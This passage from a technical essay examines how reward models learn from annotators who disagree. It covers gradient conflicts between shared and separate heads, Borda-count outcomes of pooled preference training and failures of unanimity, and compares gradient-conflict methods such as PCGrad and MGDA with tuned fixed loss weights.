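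### Case 2: separate heads on a shared encoder

Now suppose that the model knows who labelled what. Sara has a head $w_S$ and David a head $w_D$, and both read the same features. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the features of A minus the features of B. Sara's score difference is $w_S^\top\Delta\phi$ and David's is $w_D^\top\Delta\phi$. Sara still picks A and David still picks B. The gradients that their losses send back to the encoder, through $\Delta\phi$, are

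$$-\big(1-\sigma(w_S^\top\Delta\phi)\big)\,w_S \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma(w_D^\top\Delta\phi)\,w_D.$$

If the heads are exact opposites, $w_D=-w_S$, these two expressions are equal and the cosine is +1. For example, if a single feature measures brevity, with $w_S=1$, $w_D=-1$ and $\Delta\phi=0.2$, both gradients are −0.45, so both losses fall if the encoder separates the short answer from the long one more clearly. Sara's and David's labels can therefore help the encoder learn the same feature even if they disagree about every comparison.

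At other angles, the cosine between these two gradients is the negative of the cosine between the heads. Perpendicular heads give 0 and identical heads give −1, the same as with one shared score. The conflict therefore depends on how the heads are initialized. If both begin as copies of one pretrained reward head, disputed comparisons at first produce fully opposed gradients on the features, and the gradients remain partly opposed until the heads are 90 degrees apart. If both begin at zero and train on the same disputed comparisons, the heads move in opposite directions in the first step while the encoder receives no gradient. From the second step on, the cosine between the gradients is +1.

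*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* reaches the same conclusion for linear regression. Two tasks can share one feature if the cosine between their ideal solutions is close to 1 or −1, because a head can reverse the sign. The paper adds that similar solutions aren't enough. In one simulation the cosine was 0.96, but the inputs of the two tasks varied mostly along different directions, and joint training hurt the target task until the other task had many examples. If Sara labels only cooking questions and David only medical ones, training on both sets of labels could cause the same problem even if both judge by length.

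An experiment with artificial users shows how much the sign of a user's weight matters. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 users with different tastes who judged responses from the same pool. Users disagreed on 37% of the response pairs. Using a pretrained reward model's frozen features, the model learned one direction shared by all users and one weight per user. With weights of either sign, it correctly predicted 89% of held-out choices. A competing method that allows only non-negative weights predicted 51%, about as good as guessing. The competing method caught up when it had two directions, because one could then point opposite to the other.

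Few of the real people tested seem to have consistently wanted the opposite of what most others wanted. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the one-direction model five times to 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries, and only 13 of the 1,000 resulting weights had the reversed sign. The personal weights also didn't improve predictions. However, the method could miss weaker preferences or ones that the features don't capture well.

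### Case 3: people who attend to different features

Suppose instead that Sara judges only by brevity and David only by friendliness. For each comparison, let $z_1$ be the difference in brevity between A and B and $z_2$ the difference in friendliness. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. Sara picks A when $z_1$ is positive, and David picks A when $z_2$ is. Each has a separate head, but the encoder can output only one number per comparison:

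$$u = z_1\cos\theta + z_2\sin\theta.$$

The angle $\theta$, between 0 and 90 degrees, sets the mixture. The point $(z_1,z_2)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and Sara's head errs when $u$ and $z_1$ have different signs. This happens in two wedges of angle $\theta$ each, so

$$\text{Sara's accuracy} = 1-\frac{\theta}{180^\circ}, \qquad \text{David's accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{\theta}{180^\circ}.$$

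At $\theta=0$ the encoder outputs only brevity, which gives Sara 100% accuracy and David 50%. The even compromise, at 45 degrees, gives each of them 75%. Their accuracies always add up to 150%. An encoder with two outputs can keep both features and reach 100% for both people.

Here each person has their own head, so the labels don't contradict each other, but Sara's and David's tasks compete for room in the encoder. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* gives a larger example with $k$ unrelated regression tasks, each of which has an error of 1 if the model ignores it. With $r$ features, the smallest possible total error is $k-r$. For ten people with unrelated criteria and an encoder with four features, the minimum is 6. The competition ends once there are as many features as tasks. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues,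 2023) shows that a linear network trained with any positive task weights then reaches every task's optimum at once.

When there are too few features, minimizing a weighted sum of the losses may not produce a fair compromise. If the encoder outputs only brevity, Sara's loss can get as close to zero as we like, while David's stays at 0.69. At 45 degrees, each person's loss is at least 0.5, because $u$ leaves that much uncertainty about what either of them will pick. The unweighted total is therefore 0.69 for serving one person and at least 1.0 for the even compromise. With any other weights, serving one of them still gives a lower total than the compromise. A developer who minimizes a weighted sum would get a model that predicts one person's choices very well and guesses the other's.

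Hu, Xian and colleagues prove a related result for squared error, where weighted sums of the losses can miss some Pareto-optimal trade-offs once there are three or more tasks. With a single feature, weighted sums can reach every such trade-off only if one can flip the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions so that no two are negatively correlated. Two people with opposite tastes meet this condition, but random sets of tasks rarely do as their number grows. Hu, Xian and colleagues also trained a one-feature linear network to predict the torques of three robot arms. Solutions from 100,000 random weightings clustered where one or two tasks did well, while MGDA found a balanced one. So MGDA may be useful when people compete for a model's limited capacity, although it can't learn from a single disputed comparison with one shared score. These results cover only linear networks in which all tasks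 have the same inputs.

A proposed remedy for weighted sums is to choose at random between two networks. If a coin toss decides between an encoder for brevity and one for friendliness, Sara and David each get 75% accuracy on average, the same as with the even compromise. But their average loss can approach 0.35, while the compromise can't get below 0.5. This remedy requires storing two encoders, so it is a form of capacity separation.

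### Telling contradiction from competition

We can't use the gradient cosine to distinguish contradictory labels from competition for capacity. In the example with brevity and friendliness, once both heads have adapted to the current encoder, only changes in $\theta$ still matter. Turning the encoder towards brevity helps Sara and hurts David by definition, so their encoder gradients have a cosine of −1 at every compromise between the two extremes. The gradients also have a cosine of −1 when two people label one comparison differently under a shared score.

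Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model lacks capacity or lacks information about who is choosing. If the same two people share a single score in a network of unlimited size, the model can match both of them on the half of comparisons where they agree, but only one of them on each of the rest. Their accuracies therefore again add up to at most 150%, or 75% each if the disagreements are split evenly. One more feature raises both accuracies to 100% in the model with separate heads and a narrow encoder. More capacity can't do this for the shared score, because the model also needs information about whose choice it is predicting.

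*ConflictGuide* (2026), which sorts training conflicts by cause, lists annotator disagreement under conflicts in the data. It separately classifies conflicts that disappear when the objectives have independent parameters as optimization artifacts. That test is ambiguous for annotators, because a separate model for each person would also fit contradictory labels. A clearer test is to enlarge the shared network without including the annotator's identity in its input. If the labels contradict each other, some error will remain at any size.

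### Why minibatches rarely show a cosine of −1

Developers estimate gradients from minibatches, small random samples of the data. Yu and colleagues point to this randomness as one reason a cosine of −1 is rare. Other reasons are specific to annotators, and these matter for interpreting measurements.

People who disagree often still agree more than they disagree. Suppose that Sara and David both label the same 32 comparisons under one shared score, that all score differences are still zero, and that the vectors $\nabla D$ for different comparisons are equally long and perpendicular. The cosine between their gradients is then

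$$\frac{\text{agreements} - \text{disagreements}}{32}.$$

If they disagree on 8 of the 32, the cosine is +0.5, even though each of those 8 comparisons on its own gives −1.

Annotators also share few comparisons. GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts that Davani and colleagues used alongside the Gab corpus, has 82 annotators and three to five labels per post. If posts were assigned at random, any two annotators would share about 3.5% of their posts, or roughly one in a batch of 32. If two batches of 32 share a single comparison and the annotators disagree on it, the cosine is only about −0.03 under the same assumptions as before.

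The vectors $\nabla D$ for different prompts aren't really perpendicular, because features such as length occur everywhere. Suppose that a share $s$ of each vector's squared length lies along one common direction for brevity and the rest is unrelated. Sara always favours short answers and David long ones, and they label $n$ different comparisons each. At equal scores, the cosine is

$$-\frac{ns}{ns + 1 - s}.$$

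With $s=0.01$, this is −0.01 for single comparisons, −0.24 for batches of 32 and −0.91 for batches of 1,000. A steady difference in taste can therefore be hard to detect in small batches, and cosines from experiments with different batch sizes aren't directly comparable.

Low overlap makes one recent measurement hard to interpret. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained a language model on one preference objective and then another, and compared the two objectives' gradients over 83.9 million trainable parameters. The mean cosines were between −0.007 and +0.028. But in one of their four datasets, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, the two sets of comparisons shared only 0.86% of their prompts and contained no pair with opposite labels. The near-zero cosines for that dataset are therefore not evidence about what happens when two people label the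 same comparison differently.

At such values PCGrad hardly changes training. If two conflicting gradients are equally long, the sum of their projections is

$$(1-\cos\phi_{12})\,(g_1+g_2),$$

which has the same direction as the plain sum. At a cosine of −0.03, the step is just 3% longer. *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) proves more generally that the projection changes the update very little when the cosine is near zero. When it trained a video model on two tasks, the cosine soon settled near zero, and from then on the runs with and without projection followed almost the same curve.

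## Theory: what a single reward learns from pooled disagreement

If a share $p$ of people pick A over B, and these are the only responses compared, pooled training produces a model that predicts $p$. With three or more responses to the same prompt, each score is used in several comparisons, and there may be no set of scores that matches all the shares at once. The result then depends on how the loss weighs errors on different comparisons and on how freely the model can set each score.

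### When every response has its own score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyzed the case with unlimited data, randomly drawn pairs and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. They proved that pooled training then ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century French mathematician. The Borda count of a response $y$ is the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn response $y'$:

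$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big],$$

where a comparison of $y$ with itself counts as one half.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the pooled loss, its derivative with respect to each score is zero, which means that

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big].$$

The right side increases with $r(y)$ and depends on $y$ only through $r(y)$, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score. The model matches each response's average win rate but may mispredict individual comparisons.

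An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues has three groups of people, who value responses A, B and C as follows.

| Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average utility** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Borda count** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. B still gets the highest score, because 90% prefer B to C while only 60% prefer A to C. Solving the equation above gives scores of about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 46% of people pick A over B, although 60% do, and more data wouldn't correct this error.

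Borda count uses only the order in which each person ranks the responses. The 60% who value A at 10 would add as much to its count if they valued it at 4. Whether this is a flaw depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose mostly well-off users slightly prefer not to read about grants for poor students. Pooled training would then hide information that matters a great deal to a minority. But they also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

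*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example similar to Sara and David's. One type of user values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another type has the reverse values, and a third values only the medium summary, at 1. The types are equally common and choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium summary, but the medium summary has the highest Borda count. Its score is only about 0.01 higher, so a policy trained with $\beta=1$ would produce all three lengths almost equally often. Training on the average reward would make the long and short summaries each 1.4 times as likely as the medium one.

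Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average utility give the same ranking if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each, under a mild condition on that distribution. Random lapses of attention could produce deviations like these. But if some people love a response and others hate it, while opinions on the other responses vary less, the distributions differ.

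A different loss can't solve the problem in general, because anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information. Suppose everyone values A at 0, while half the people value B at 3 and the other half at −1. B is better on average, but if people always pick the option they value more, half pick A and half pick B. If the values of B were 1 and −3 instead, A would be better on average, but the labels would be the same. Extra assumptions can help. For example, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) recovers the ranking by average utility when preferences vary symmetrically across the population.

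Borda count also depends on which responses the developer samples. In the table's example, A overtakes B if C makes up less than a quarter of the sampled responses, even if everyone's preferences stay the same. To check how common such reversals are, Shirali and colleagues estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer option appears could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top option for 136. Chatbot data may be more prone to this effect than survey data, since a language model often generates many near-copies of one answer.

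### When responses share parameters

With free scores, disagreement about other comparisons can't overturn a preference that everyone shares. If everyone prefers A to B, anyone who ranks B above a third response also ranks A above it, so A has the higher Borda count.

Real reward models can't set each response's score independently. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study a model with fixed features, where training adjusts only the weights $w$ in the score $w^\top\phi$. Each person also judges responses by a weighted sum of these features, but with their own weights. For the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses, the researchers construct cases in which everyone prefers one response but the trained model scores it below the alternative, even if everyone labels every pair. They call the violated requirement Pareto optimality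 or unanimity. I use "unanimity" because the requirement concerns pairs of responses, while Pareto optimality in multi-task learning concerns parameter settings.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example involving only one person and three responses. Suppose the responses have two features, brevity and friendliness, which the person weights at 0.5 and 1. Response A is at $(1, 0)$, B at $(0, 0)$ and C at $(-0.1, 0.1)$, so C is slightly longer and slightly friendlier than B. The person values A, B and C at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and so prefers C to B.

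If the model's weight vector must have length 1, the total loss over the three pairs is lowest at weights of about $(1.00, 0.06)$, which give A a score of 1.00, B a score of 0 and C a score of −0.09. The model then ranks B above C, although the only person in the data prefers C. Weights in that person's own direction would rank all three correctly, but their loss is higher, 1.68 against 1.34. A is far from both B and C, so putting nearly all the weight on brevity reduces the loss a lot. B and C are so close together that their comparison hardly affects the total. Without the limit on the vector's length, multiplying the correct weights by a large number would bring all three losses close to zero.

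Disagreement can impose a similar limit even when nobody sets one. Suppose Sara and Mia value brevity and friendliness equally, while David values length and friendliness equally. Each labels all six pairs of the four responses below. The last column gives the scores that minimize the pooled loss.

| Response | Brevity | Friendliness | Value to Sara and Mia | Value to David | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
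| P | 4 | 1 | 5 | −3 | 0.84 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.26 |
| R | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three people prefer R to S, because R is just as long and a little friendlier. The model ranks S above R because its weights are 0.26 for brevity and −0.18 for friendliness, so it penalizes friendliness even though all three people like it.

The five disputed pairs cause this. In each of them the shorter response wins by two votes to one, and the score difference that fits such a split is 0.69, whether brevity differs by 1 or by 4. A weight on brevity alone would put P's score four times as far above S's as Q's is. Since P is also the friendliest response, a negative weight on friendliness lowers its score. The unanimous pair, R and S, pushes the friendliness weight up, but only weakly because the two responses are so similar. Without David's labels, lengthening the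 weight vector in Sara's and Mia's direction would keep lowering the loss on every pair, including R against S, but long vectors incur a high loss on his labels.

The error on R and S is small, since the model predicts that 49.5% of people prefer R, but it grows when the model scores new responses. A response three units friendlier than S and just as long would score 0.55 lower than S, so the policy would learn to avoid it.

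At the pooled minimum, the model reverses a judgment that all three people share. Gradient-conflict methods can't correct this once training has reached that point, because the point is Pareto-stationary.

Ge and colleagues proved that a loss that counts only which response the majority prefers in each pair also violates unanimity. They propose a voting rule that considers only rankings consistent with every unanimous preference. It works by solving a series of small optimization problems, which is very different from how developers train reward models.

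### Larger models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the problem can still occur with more flexible reward models. The score can be a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the network's parameters stay within a suitable finite bound. Three people are enough to cause the problem in both cases.

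The proof for polynomials uses enough disputed responses that only one polynomial gives them all their best scores. It then adds a near-copy of one response. Everyone considers the near-copy slightly better, but the polynomial scores it lower because it lies in a direction in which the polynomial decreases. For degree $d$, the proof uses $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. For networks, the number grows with the cube of the width.

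Hollender and Kraiczy fix the size of the model first and then build a dataset on which it fails. This order matters because a big enough model could give every response in that dataset its own score and, by the Borda result, would then preserve unanimous judgments. The theorems therefore don't establish that a network with billions of parameters would fail on any dataset developers actually use. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers of fixed size.

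The theory makes other assumptions that often fail in practice. It keeps the features fixed, but Halpern and colleagues point out that developers often train them together with the final layer. Joint training could produce features that separate R from S more clearly. On the other hand, developers often stop before reaching the exact minimum that the theory assumes, or penalize large weights. The example with one person suggests that such limits could cause reversals even without disagreement. Both papers are theoretical, so it remains unknown how often real reward models reverse unanimous preferences. Complete unanimity is also rare among many annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the result more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

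They also found a condition on the data that restores unanimity for linear rewards. Each comparison corresponds to a difference between two feature vectors. If these differences have equal length and point in all directions equally often, and at least two people have different tastes, the trained reward matches every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that nobody compared. With such data and a weight vector of fixed length, each person's loss depends only on the angle between the model's weights and their own. If the model got a unanimous preference wrong, rotating its weights could reduce the angle to everyone's weights at once. That would lower every loss, so the model can't have been at the minimum.

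Hollender and Kraiczy show with another counterexample that covering all directions evenly isn't enough if the differences vary in length. A developer can make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering all directions evenly is harder, especially with 4,096 features, and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

Some errors remain however much capacity the model has. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This can happen even if each person's own ranking is consistent. The three Borda counts are then equal, so the model gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from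 differences between responses that the model's features miss, and the other from preference shares that no single score can match. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more cycles like this one.

In their experiments on simulated preferences, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. If richer features keep all the information in the simpler ones, a model using them can produce any scores the simpler model can, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise. The higher loss with larger representations must therefore come from how the experiments fitted the scores.

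### Labels that record consensus

Shirali and colleagues tested whether more informative labels help a single model learn the average reward. Their method uses a property of Bradley-Terry choices. Let $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ be the differences between two responses' rewards for three types of user. If one person of each type chooses and all three agree, the probability that they agree on the first response is

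$$\sigma(\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\Delta_3).$$

The sum is three times the average difference, so consensus labels reveal the average that anonymous labels hide.

The experiment used pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and three simulated types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length text. In the anonymous condition, one randomly chosen type labelled each pair. In the consensus condition, the researchers repeatedly drew a choice from each of the three types until all three choices matched, and used that choice as the label. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model separately on each set of labels and checked how often each trained version ranked test pairs in the same order as the average reward.

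| Trained model | Anonymous labels | Consensus labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Policy trained directly on comparisons | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Consensus labels improved both results by 4.3 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from cleaner labels, since three users who agree are less likely to have chosen by chance than one user. The reward model trained on anonymous labels was right on about 90% of pairs, so pooling did limited damage in this setting.

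The method needs many choices per label where people disagree most. If one type prefers the first response by 4 points, another prefers the second by 4 and the third is indifferent, all three agree in 1.8% of rounds. A single consensus label would take about 57 rounds, or 170 choices. The method also relies on people sometimes choosing against their own preferences. Sara and David would each choose the same answer about sleep every time, so repeating the question would never produce a consensus.

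Without such repetition, the method discards every disputed comparison. Shirali and colleagues study a broad class of losses that train the policy directly. They prove that with more than three types of user, any such loss that reliably finds the best policy for the average reward must ignore comparisons on which the types disagree. They suggest using those comparisons by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

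## Controlled comparisons: gradient-conflict methods against weighted sums of losses

Each gradient-conflict method produced a direction for Sara and David that was a weighted sum of their two gradients. PCGrad's direction $(2,3)$, for example, is 1.25 times Sara's gradient plus 3 times David's. Ordinary training on a weighted sum of losses keeps the weights fixed, while these methods recompute them at every step. The extra computation is worthwhile only if it produces better models than fixed weights do. Researchers have tested this mainly on images, translation and simulated robots.

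### The plain sum as a baseline

Papers that introduce a gradient-conflict method typically report that it beats the plain sum of the losses. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, by Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, argues that the plain sum had looked worse than it was because of random variation between runs and a lack of regularization. Regularization stops a network from memorizing its training data, commonly by penalizing large parameter values or by randomly switching off parts of the network during training (dropout).

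Kurin and colleagues ran every method in the same code, tuned regularization for each one and repeated the runs. They chose each model on validation data and reported results on separate test data. Several earlier papers had reported validation results, which tend to be too optimistic.

The table covers three of their datasets. Multi-MNIST images contain two overlapping digits, and CelebA has 200,000 photographs of faces, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Cityscapes contains street scenes in which the network labels each pixel and estimates its depth. GradDrop randomly drops either the positive or the negative gradient entries where tasks disagree about the sign. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

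| Method | Multi-MNIST accuracy | CelebA accuracy | CelebA minutes per epoch | Cityscapes pixel accuracy | Cityscapes minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 94.8% | 90.9% | 4.8 | 92.0% | 5.4 |
| PCGrad | 94.8% | 90.9% | 169 | 92.0% | 7.0 |
| MGDA | 94.8% | 90.2% | 11.7 | 91.9% | 12.1 |
| GradDrop | 93.5% | 91.0% | 5.0 | 91.9% | 8.7 |

No method consistently beat the plain sum of losses, and MGDA was clearly worse on CelebA. On CelebA, PCGrad took 35 times as long as the plain sum because it computes 40 separate gradients at each step.

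Earlier papers had also reported that PCGrad beat the plain sum on simulated robot tasks. Kurin and colleagues put the tasks' rewards on a common scale, enlarged the store of past experience that the network learns from, and added a penalty on large parameter values. With these changes, no method did significantly better than the plain sum on either 10 or 50 tasks. One run on 50 tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and nine days with PCGrad. The experiments didn't include CAGrad or Nash-MTL.

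### Are these methods a form of regularization?

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the methods help mainly by reducing overfitting. When they removed dropout and the penalty on CelebA, the plain sum overfitted sooner than the other methods. But its best accuracy before that point was comparable to theirs, so stopping early was enough to match them. The plain sum also brought every task's training loss close to its minimum, so conflict wasn't preventing the network from fitting the tasks.

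They give two reasons why the methods could act as regularizers. MGDA and PCGrad can stop at points where gradient descent on the plain sum would continue, much as early stopping does. With three or more tasks, PCGrad's random order of projections also adds noise. In another test, a version of GradDrop that ignored gradient signs performed about as well on CelebA as the original, which is hard to explain if GradDrop works by resolving sign conflicts. The researchers consider regularization only a partial explanation, and they don't rule out settings where the plain sum does worse.

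### Tuned weights as a baseline

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues set a harder test by training models with many fixed weights and plotting the best trade-offs between the tasks. In one experiment, a network translated English into French and Chinese. They gave French nine weights, from 10% to 90%, and tried six learning rates with each, for a total of 54 models. They used a small network to increase interference between the tasks, which should have favoured the gradient-conflict methods.

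PCGrad, MGDA and the other methods all produced results on the same trade-off curve as the fixed weights, so none improved on it. In most runs, the weights these methods computed barely changed during training.

The gradient-conflict methods did worse on French and Romanian, which had 41 million and only 610,000 training examples respectively. Fixed weights of about 0.3 for Romanian and 0.7 for French gave the best test results on both languages at once. The gradient-conflict methods ended up with nearly equal weights and did much worse on test data, although their training losses still lay on the trade-off curve. Xin and colleagues conclude that these methods may not be effective regularizers.

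Computing separate gradients cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. A network with four times as many layers, trained on a weighted sum of the losses, ran at a similar speed and did better on both languages.

The plain sum wasn't always a good choice. On Cityscapes, the loss for labelling pixels is about ten times as large as the loss for depth, and most of the best models were trained with a labelling weight below 0.2. Kurin and colleagues, however, had found that the plain sum worked despite the same imbalance.

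Xin and colleagues also showed that tuning can easily create an apparent improvement. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. When the team simulated many such searches with slightly different starting rates, the best results varied six to seven times as much as they did between random seeds. Repeating runs with several seeds therefore doesn't rule out a tuning effect if the learning rates are far apart. Published error rates on CelebA also varied, from 8.7% to 10.0% for the plain sum and from 8.3% to 10.8% for MGDA.

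### What fixed weights cannot reach

If all losses are convex, every Pareto-optimal compromise minimizes some weighted sum. Hu, Xian and colleagues replied that this theory doesn't explain the experiments, because neural network losses aren't convex. They proved that even in linear networks, fixed weights can miss some of these compromises.

For example, suppose three people rate responses by different criteria, and each pair of criteria has a correlation of −0.25. Each person has a separate head, but they share an encoder that outputs only one feature. The most even-handed feature explains 36% of the variance in each person's ratings, and no other feature does better for one person without doing worse for another. Three other features, one per person, each explain 83% of the variance in that person's ratings and 21% in each of the others'.

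Whatever weights the developer chooses, at least one lopsided feature has a weighted average of about 42% or more, while the even-handed feature always has an average of 36%. Minimizing a weighted sum of squared errors will therefore never select the even-handed feature. MGDA could find a balanced solution for the three robot arms because it doesn't minimize a fixed weighted sum.

Hu, Xian and colleagues say they don't aim to refute Xin and colleagues' experiments, and they don't recommend any particular method. In their linear setting, a reward model with 4,096 features and separate heads for ten groups would have more than enough features to avoid the problem, but the proof doesn't cover training the whole network.

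### Larger experiments and later re-evaluations

*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) compared the methods on DomainNet, where the network identifies objects in six styles of image. DomainNet resembles preference data more closely than most benchmarks do, because the task is the same across its datasets while the inputs differ. However, its labels don't contradict each other as Sara's and David's do.

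In the smaller of two networks, tuned weights gave an average accuracy of 48.0%, equal weights 46.8%, and PCGrad and CAGrad 42.8% each. The researchers caution that these gradient methods were not designed for this kind of data. On CelebA, tuned weights reached 91.28%, CAGrad 91.27% and equal weights 91.23%, differences too small to rank the methods. Gradient conflicts became more common late in training on CelebA while the loss kept falling, so removing them at every step may be unnecessary.

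More recent work has mostly found tuned weights hard to beat. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, tried 20 sets of fixed weights on each of three datasets of street or indoor scenes. The table gives the average change in performance from training a separate network for each task, so higher is better. FairGrad is a newer gradient method based on a family of fairness rules.

| Method | NuScenes | CityScapes | NYUv2 |
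|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −1.14% | −10.62% | −0.97% |
| Best of 20 fixed weightings | +0.44% | +1.42% | +6.73% |
| PCGrad | −4.41% | −10.07% | +1.04% |
| FairGrad | −0.67% | −0.65% | +6.35% |

The best fixed weights had the highest average on all three datasets. On NYUv2, both the fixed weights and FairGrad beat separate networks at labelling pixels and estimating depth, but did worse at estimating the orientation of surfaces. That drop was smaller with FairGrad (1.04%) than with the best fixed weights (3.29%). This doesn't prove that fixed weights can't match FairGrad, since a search aimed at reducing such drops might have chosen different weights.

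The search was also slow. On NYUv2, 20 runs with fixed weights take about eight times as long as one run of FairGrad, and a single run on NuScenes takes 156 hours. Yang and colleagues therefore developed a method that estimates good weights during the first fifth of a run and then keeps them fixed. It improved the average on NuScenes by 0.37%, close to the improvement from the best of the 20 searched weightings.

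Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning*, found that gradient-conflict methods performed inconsistently across image datasets. Poor results on some tasks were strongly related to differences in gradient length, but not to the angle between gradients. Rescaling the losses to balance these lengths worked about as well as an extensive search for loss weights. But rescaling could fail when people disagree about a comparison and one shared score is trained on both judgments, because the two gradients would be exactly opposed and would cancel if made equally long.

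### What counts as a fair win

A gradient-conflict method should have to beat well-tuned fixed weights, since beating the plain sum may only show that equal weights were a poor choice. Every method also needs a proper search over learning rates and regularization, and runs with several seeds. Poor tuning can put the new method at a disadvantage. *NTKMTL* (2025) reports that several papers using QM9, a benchmark with 11 molecular properties to predict, shared code that lowered the learning rate too quickly for training to finish. Correcting this substantially improved the results of several methods that adjust loss weights during training, while those of the plain sum, PCGrad and CAGrad changed little.

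Kirchdorfer, Amiri Elyasi and Stuckenschmidt (2026), in *On the Potential of Multi-Task Learning in Predictive Process Monitoring*, come close to this standard. They compared 13 methods, including fixed weights chosen by search, at predicting what happens next in business and hospital processes. They used nine datasets and three seeds, and tuned the learning rate for each method. The methods didn't differ significantly overall, but in small networks equal weights were among the worst and Nash-MTL did well. This fits the theory that balancing matters more when capacity is scarce. However, they tried only three learning rates, each ten times the last, so the ranking may partly reflect this wide spacing, which Xin and colleagues warned about.

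A gradient method may also do better on a goal other than average accuracy. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, trained language models on several phrasings of the same instruction and treated each phrasing much like a task. For each parameter, one of his methods keeps only the gradient entries with the majority sign. When training updated all of a model's parameters, this method and a similar one nearly halved the variation in results between phrasings while reducing accuracy only slightly. Simply adding varied phrasings to the training data gave the highest accuracy.

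That success may not carry over to annotators, who may prefer different answers, whereas different phrasings of an instruction should lead to the same one. If a method chose the gradient's sign by counting annotators, it would discard the minority's gradients on every disputed comparison. The model would then move towards predicting the majority's choice with certainty, even if only 51% of annotators made it.

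### Choosing weights when the tasks are people

To tune weights, a developer tries several sets and keeps the one with the best validation score, but computing that score requires deciding how much each task counts. In the French and Chinese experiment, MGDA did better than PCGrad when French made up 90% of the final score, and worse when the languages counted equally. If the tasks are learning from Sara's feedback and learning from David's, the developer has to decide how much each person matters before tuning.

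With one shared score, tuning may reproduce that decision. Suppose 70% of people pick the short answer about sleep. Tuning will lead back to a prediction of 70% if the validation score counts every person equally, and to 50% if it counts the two camps equally.

Tuning the loss weights can be more useful when each person has a separate output head. If David labelled only 50 comparisons, giving them a high weight might make the network memorize them and predict his other choices less well. The training weight that gives the best predictions for David may therefore be lower than the weight he should get in the final evaluation, just as a low training weight worked best for Romanian.

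The developer must also decide whether a large gain for one person can make up for a loss to another. On NYUv2, the best fixed weights gave a higher average than FairGrad, but FairGrad did less harm to the task that lost out. A developer who wants nobody to end up much worse off than with a personal model might prefer FairGrad's result.

Searching for the best weight for each annotator quickly becomes impractical as the number of annotators grows. With nine options for each ratio between weights, two annotators require 9 combinations and ten require about 387 million. Royer and colleagues used a more efficient search that trains 12 models at once and regularly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best, but they applied it to at most eight tasks. A developer with hundreds of annotators would probably have to weight groups instead, or use a simple rule such as equal weight per person.

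Royer and colleagues also point out that changing a dataset's weight is equivalent, on average, to changing how often it is sampled during training. A developer could therefore weight people equally by sampling each person's comparisons equally often.

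## Controlled experiments: when joint training hurts and what capacity changes

Tuning the loss weights only chooses among the compromises a given network can reach. Other experiments used a simple training method and varied the network size, the amount of data or the set of tasks. They show when joint training hurts and how much a larger network helps.

### Which tasks help each other

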